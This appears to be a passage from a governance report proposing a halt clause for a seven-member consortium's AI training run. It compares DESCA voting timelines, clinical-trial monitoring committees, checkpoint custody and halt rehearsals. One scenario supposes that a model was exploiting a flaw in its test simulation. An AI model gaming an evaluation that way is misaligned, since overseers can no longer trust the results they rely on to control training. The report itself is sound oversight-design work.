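Suppose the evaluators' institution asks for an extraordinary meeting on day 20. The chair must give at least seven days' notice, so the assembly meets on day 27 and votes to halt. The decision becomes binding only once the members accept the minutes. The chair has ten days to send a draft, and the members then have 15 days to object to its accuracy. The halt becomes binding on day 42 if the chair sends the draft the same day as the vote, or on day 52 if the chair takes the full ten days.

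A written vote can be quicker. Members get at least ten days to respond to a proposal, and four of the seven must agree, which allows a decision on day 30. But any member with sufficient grounds has another 15 days to veto the result, so a cautious coordinator might wait until day 45 to confirm it.

Members who oppose a halt can also delay it by staying away from meetings. If three of them miss the meeting on day 27, the assembly cannot decide anything. The chair then has to call an ordinary meeting with 14 days' notice. If the same three miss that too, the chair has to call an extraordinary meeting on day 48, which can decide without them. The period for objecting to that meeting's minutes would end on day 63, three days after the run ends.

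DESCA's rules for larger projects are slower still. An extraordinary assembly requires 15 days' notice and a request from a third of the members or an executive board.

A host that agrees with the evaluators can stop its own machine without waiting for any of this. If another host ignores a binding decision, the assembly can find it in breach of the agreement and give it 30 days to comply. The assembly must wait until those 30 days have passed before it can declare the host a "defaulting party" and end its participation, unless the host cannot remedy the breach. In the example, the 30 days could not start before day 42, so the run would end first.

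The same 30 days could help a host that halted alone. Its partners might accuse it of neglecting its tasks, but a two-week pause would end before the deadline. The host would have more reason to worry about compensation. DESCA caps what a member owes its partners at once or twice its share of the project's costs, but the cap does not cover damage from a wilful act. If a court decided that the halt was a breach, the cap probably wouldn't protect the host, because it had stopped the machine deliberately.

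The European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026), the EU's model grant agreement, also lets members ask the funder to suspend the grant if exceptional circumstances make the work "impossible or excessively difficult". But they would have to pay the evaluators themselves during the suspension, so including safety pauses in the project's work plan from the start would be cheaper.

DESCA encourages projects to adapt its text, and a consortium can use that freedom to add a halt clause.

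### How clinical trials decide to stop

Clinical trials at many hospitals offer a tested model for part of such a clause. Since the early 1960s, some trials have had data monitoring committees, groups of experts who review the results while the trial is running. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), describes how they should work. The committee recommends that the trial's sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, or suspend it until a specific doubt is resolved, but the sponsor decides.

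The committee is often the only oversight group that sees results for each treatment separately, so its independence matters. Its members should have no financial ties to a commercial sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from payment for their work on the committee. The FDA also advises against appointing people with known strong views on the treatment. For a training run, similar rules would exclude employees of a rival laboratory and campaigners who want every large run stopped.

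A written charter sets out the committee's procedures, ideally before the first patient enrols. Statistical limits for stopping are usually looser for harm than for benefit, because it should take less proof to conclude that a treatment is hurting people than that it is helping them.

The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial of hormone therapy with a special plan for monitoring breast cancer, stopped one of its studies in this way. The study compared oestrogen plus progestin with a placebo in 16,608 women at 40 centres. On 31 May 2002, after an average of 5.2 of the planned 8.5 years, the monitoring board recommended stopping because breast cancer cases had crossed the limit set for them and the overall risks appeared to exceed the benefits. The hormone group had about eight more cases of invasive breast cancer a year for every 10,000 women, an estimated increase of 26 per cent, with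 a margin of error from no increase to 59 per cent. The sponsor accepted the recommendation and ended the study that July.

As a separate check, hospitals' ethics boards consider whether the trial is still acceptable at the sites they oversee, and US regulations let them suspend their approval after unexpected serious harm to participants. But they generally do not see the results for each treatment. A host in a consortium is in much the same position.

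A consortium could appoint a similar panel from outside all seven institutions, but it would have to work much faster. The FDA doubts that a committee is practical for short trials, and suggests planned pauses or a single independent monitor instead. Either would suit a 60-day run. Stopping for six hours of tests every ten days would mean five pauses totalling 30 hours, about 2 per cent of the run.

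### Terms for a halt clause

The terms below are one reasonable set for the seven-member example. The evidence for them comes from trials, grids and accelerators, and applies to AI training only by analogy.

| Subject | Suggested terms | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Triggers** | Agreed test scores halt the run for 14 days; any member can also call a 24-hour halt | Evidence for setting limits early, judgement for the scores |
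| **People** | One named contact and two deputies at every member | Evidence from security drills |
| **Time limits** | Three members can extend a 24-hour halt to 14 days | Calculations with invented figures, and judgement |
| **Orders to hosts** | Every host promises to stop within two hours of a valid call | Judgement |
| **Checkpoints** | A register lists every copy; only evaluators have access during a halt | Judgement |
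| **Who is told** | All members at once; the funder and any responsible regulator within a day | Existing duties in part, otherwise judgement |
| **Restart** | Four of the seven members must agree | Judgement |
| **Protection** | Calling or carrying out a halt in good faith is not a breach | A reading of DESCA's terms |
| **Lost time** | Members share the cost in proportion to their budgets | Judgement |

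Fixed scores can't cover a danger that nobody thought to test for, so a member also needs to be able to halt training on its own judgement. That halt is shorter because the other members have not yet accepted the reason for it. The consortium also needs a rule on retests, because frequent testing makes false alarms likely. If a test gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 reviews is 64 per cent. The consortium could require a second positive result on the same day before the 14-day halt begins.

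Calls should go to a duty officer, who checks only that the caller is on the list and has given a reason. An officer who could also judge the reason would in effect have a veto. Adding deputies raises the chance that all three hosts answer within four hours. If people respond independently and at the rate seen in the eduGAIN drill, that chance is 24 per cent with one contact per host, 63 per cent with one deputy added and 85 per cent with two.

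A one-day halt takes less than 2 per cent of the run's planned length and leaves time for a video meeting. A 72-hour halt would be safer if the deputies do not work at weekends.

Hosts can agree to consider requests for a halt, promise to carry out every valid one, or install software that stops the job automatically. The first option leaves each host with a veto. Software is fastest, but someone could tamper with it or trigger it by mistake. A promise backed by software seems best, as long as staff can also stop the job by hand. A halt order should require each host to save a checkpoint, stop the job, hold any waiting jobs and confirm these steps. Hosts should remain free to stop their own machines for other reasons.

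The simplest option during a halt is to leave the checkpoints where they are and restrict the folders to the evaluators and the few administrators they need. Moving everything to one custodian would create another copy, and a split key suits older checkpoints better than the one under test. The clause should also forbid deleting any checkpoint before the investigation ends, because the evaluators may need it to find the cause.

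DESCA already requires members to tell one another and the funder promptly about significant problems. Warning outsiders is riskier because DESCA's usual protection from claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits, doesn't cover breaches of confidentiality. A member that warned a water utility about the model could be liable for such losses if the test result was confidential. The clause should therefore list whom members may warn, which could include regulators and the operators of threatened systems. Public announcements can wait until the members know whether the details would help an attacker.

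Requiring four votes to restart, instead of letting the halt expire after 14 days, means someone has to make the case for resuming. The clause must state that DESCA's veto, notice periods and rule about minutes do not apply to decisions to halt or restart. Otherwise a single member might veto either one.

People who call a halt need protection from their partners and from their own employers. BayFOR lists a new subsection on claims against members' staff among the changes in DESCA 2.1. A clause of this kind in the *Commercial Grade Items Acceptation Methodology Consortium Agreement* stops members from suing one another's staff over the performance of the contract, except for damage from a wilful act. An evaluator who calls a halt does so on purpose, so the exception might apply to them. The clause also doesn't stop an employer from denying the evaluator a promotion. Each member should promise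 not to punish its own staff for calling a halt in good faith, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

The consortium could deduct lost computing time from the budget of the member that called the halt, but this would discourage honest alarms as well as frivolous ones. If every host lost all its computing time during a 14-day halt and seven members with equal budgets shared the loss, each would lose the equivalent of two days. The loss may be much smaller if the hosts lend the processors to other projects and return the hours later. The body that granted the allocation would have to agree to this in writing, partly because rules like LUMI's cut the allocations of projects that use their hours slowly.

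### Day 20, with and without the clause

Suppose the evaluators get their result at 09:00 on day 20. None of the agreed scores concerns water utilities, so the evaluators' institution can call only a 24-hour halt. The table compares the ordinary DESCA terms with the same terms plus the halt clause. The comparison assumes that, under the ordinary terms, nobody uses a veto and no host stops voluntarily.

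| Time since the result | DESCA terms alone | With the halt clause |
|---|---|---|
| **30 minutes** | The evaluators inform their institution | The evaluators call the duty officer |
| **1 hour** | The institution asks for a meeting | The duty officer orders all three hosts to stop |
| **2 hours** | The coordinator calls a meeting for day 27 | Two hosts have stopped; the third has not answered |
| **3 hours** | Training continues | A deputy has stopped the third host's job |
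| **6 hours** | Members read the test report | Hosts have closed the checkpoint folders; members read the test report |
| **20 hours** | Training continues | Members meet by video, and three vote to extend the halt to 14 days |
| **7 days (day 27)** | The assembly votes to halt | A second team is repeating the test with its own simulation |
| **14 days (day 34)** | Members can still object to the minutes | Members vote on whether to restart |
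| **22 days (day 42)** | The halt becomes binding | If training resumed on day 34, the model has had 28 days of it |

Under the DESCA terms alone, the model has trained for 42 days by the time the halt is binding, more than twice as long as when the evaluators raised the alarm. The two-week investigation would then last until day 56. A veto on day 27 would have prevented the halt.

The halt clause does not work perfectly in this example either. The third host's first contact does not answer, so its machine runs about an hour longer than the others. The machine's last checkpoint differs slightly from the other two, so the duty officer has to add it to the register.

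On day 34, four members can vote to resume the run if the second team's simulation shows that the model was exploiting a flaw in the first simulation. The run would then end on day 74, as long as the hosts had agreed to keep their machines available. The second simulation has to exist before the run starts, because two weeks may be too short to build a realistic one.

If the second team confirms the danger, the members could return to an earlier checkpoint and change the training data, or terminate the run. Termination should be a separate decision. If they terminate it, the hosts would release their processors, one custodian would keep an encrypted checkpoint for research, and the other members would delete their copies and sign a statement saying so. If neither option gets four votes, the run would stay halted until its allocation expired, which would terminate it without a decision. A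 deadline, perhaps a week after the first vote, would at least make the members choose.

### Rehearsing the halt

The members can test most of the clause in a few hours by running a small, harmless training job on all three machines. The job should use the same accounts and software as the real run. Someone calls a halt at a time the hosts do not know in advance, preferably outside office hours. The duty officer records when the job stops on each machine and checks the next day that it has not restarted on any of them. The engineers then resume the job from its checkpoint. Repeating the exercise a few days into the real run would take perhaps an hour of training time and would reveal any changes to staff or software since the first rehearsal.

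The members also need to practise the decision. The FDA recommends that anyone responsible for planned changes to a clinical trial discuss hypothetical scenarios with the trial's sponsor at the design stage. A consortium could give its members a worrying but inconclusive fictional test report and ask them to vote on whether to extend the halt. If only one of the seven would extend it, the evaluators should know that before they rely on the clause.

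A successful rehearsal gives limited reassurance. Even if five rehearsals in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Failed rehearsals are more informative because each one identifies something to fix.

The easiest fault to find in a rehearsal is a deputy who does not answer. The deputy may have changed jobs, or may have the telephone number of a duty officer who left last year. A deputy who answers may still lack permission to cancel the job, so the rehearsal should continue until the processors have stopped.

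A consortium may overlook a host that never agreed to the halt clause, because a university can sign the consortium agreement while a separate legal body runs its computing centre. Under DESCA, the university remains responsible for the centre's part of the work, so its partners can hold it liable, but this does not give them a way to stop the machine. Before the run, each centre should sign the halt clause itself and show where the halt order appears in its own operating instructions, because the signature will not help much if the night staff have never seen the order.

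The rehearsal should also include a search for copies of the weights. The duty officer can pick one checkpoint, ask every member to list its copies, and compare the answers with the register. Storage administrators can then search for files with the same hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. This finds exact copies, such as those in an automatic backup, but misses any that have been compressed or converted to another format, so the administrators should also look for unusually large files and check who has downloaded from the checkpoint folder. Evaluators often make compressed or converted copies for their own tests and may not think of them as copies of the model.
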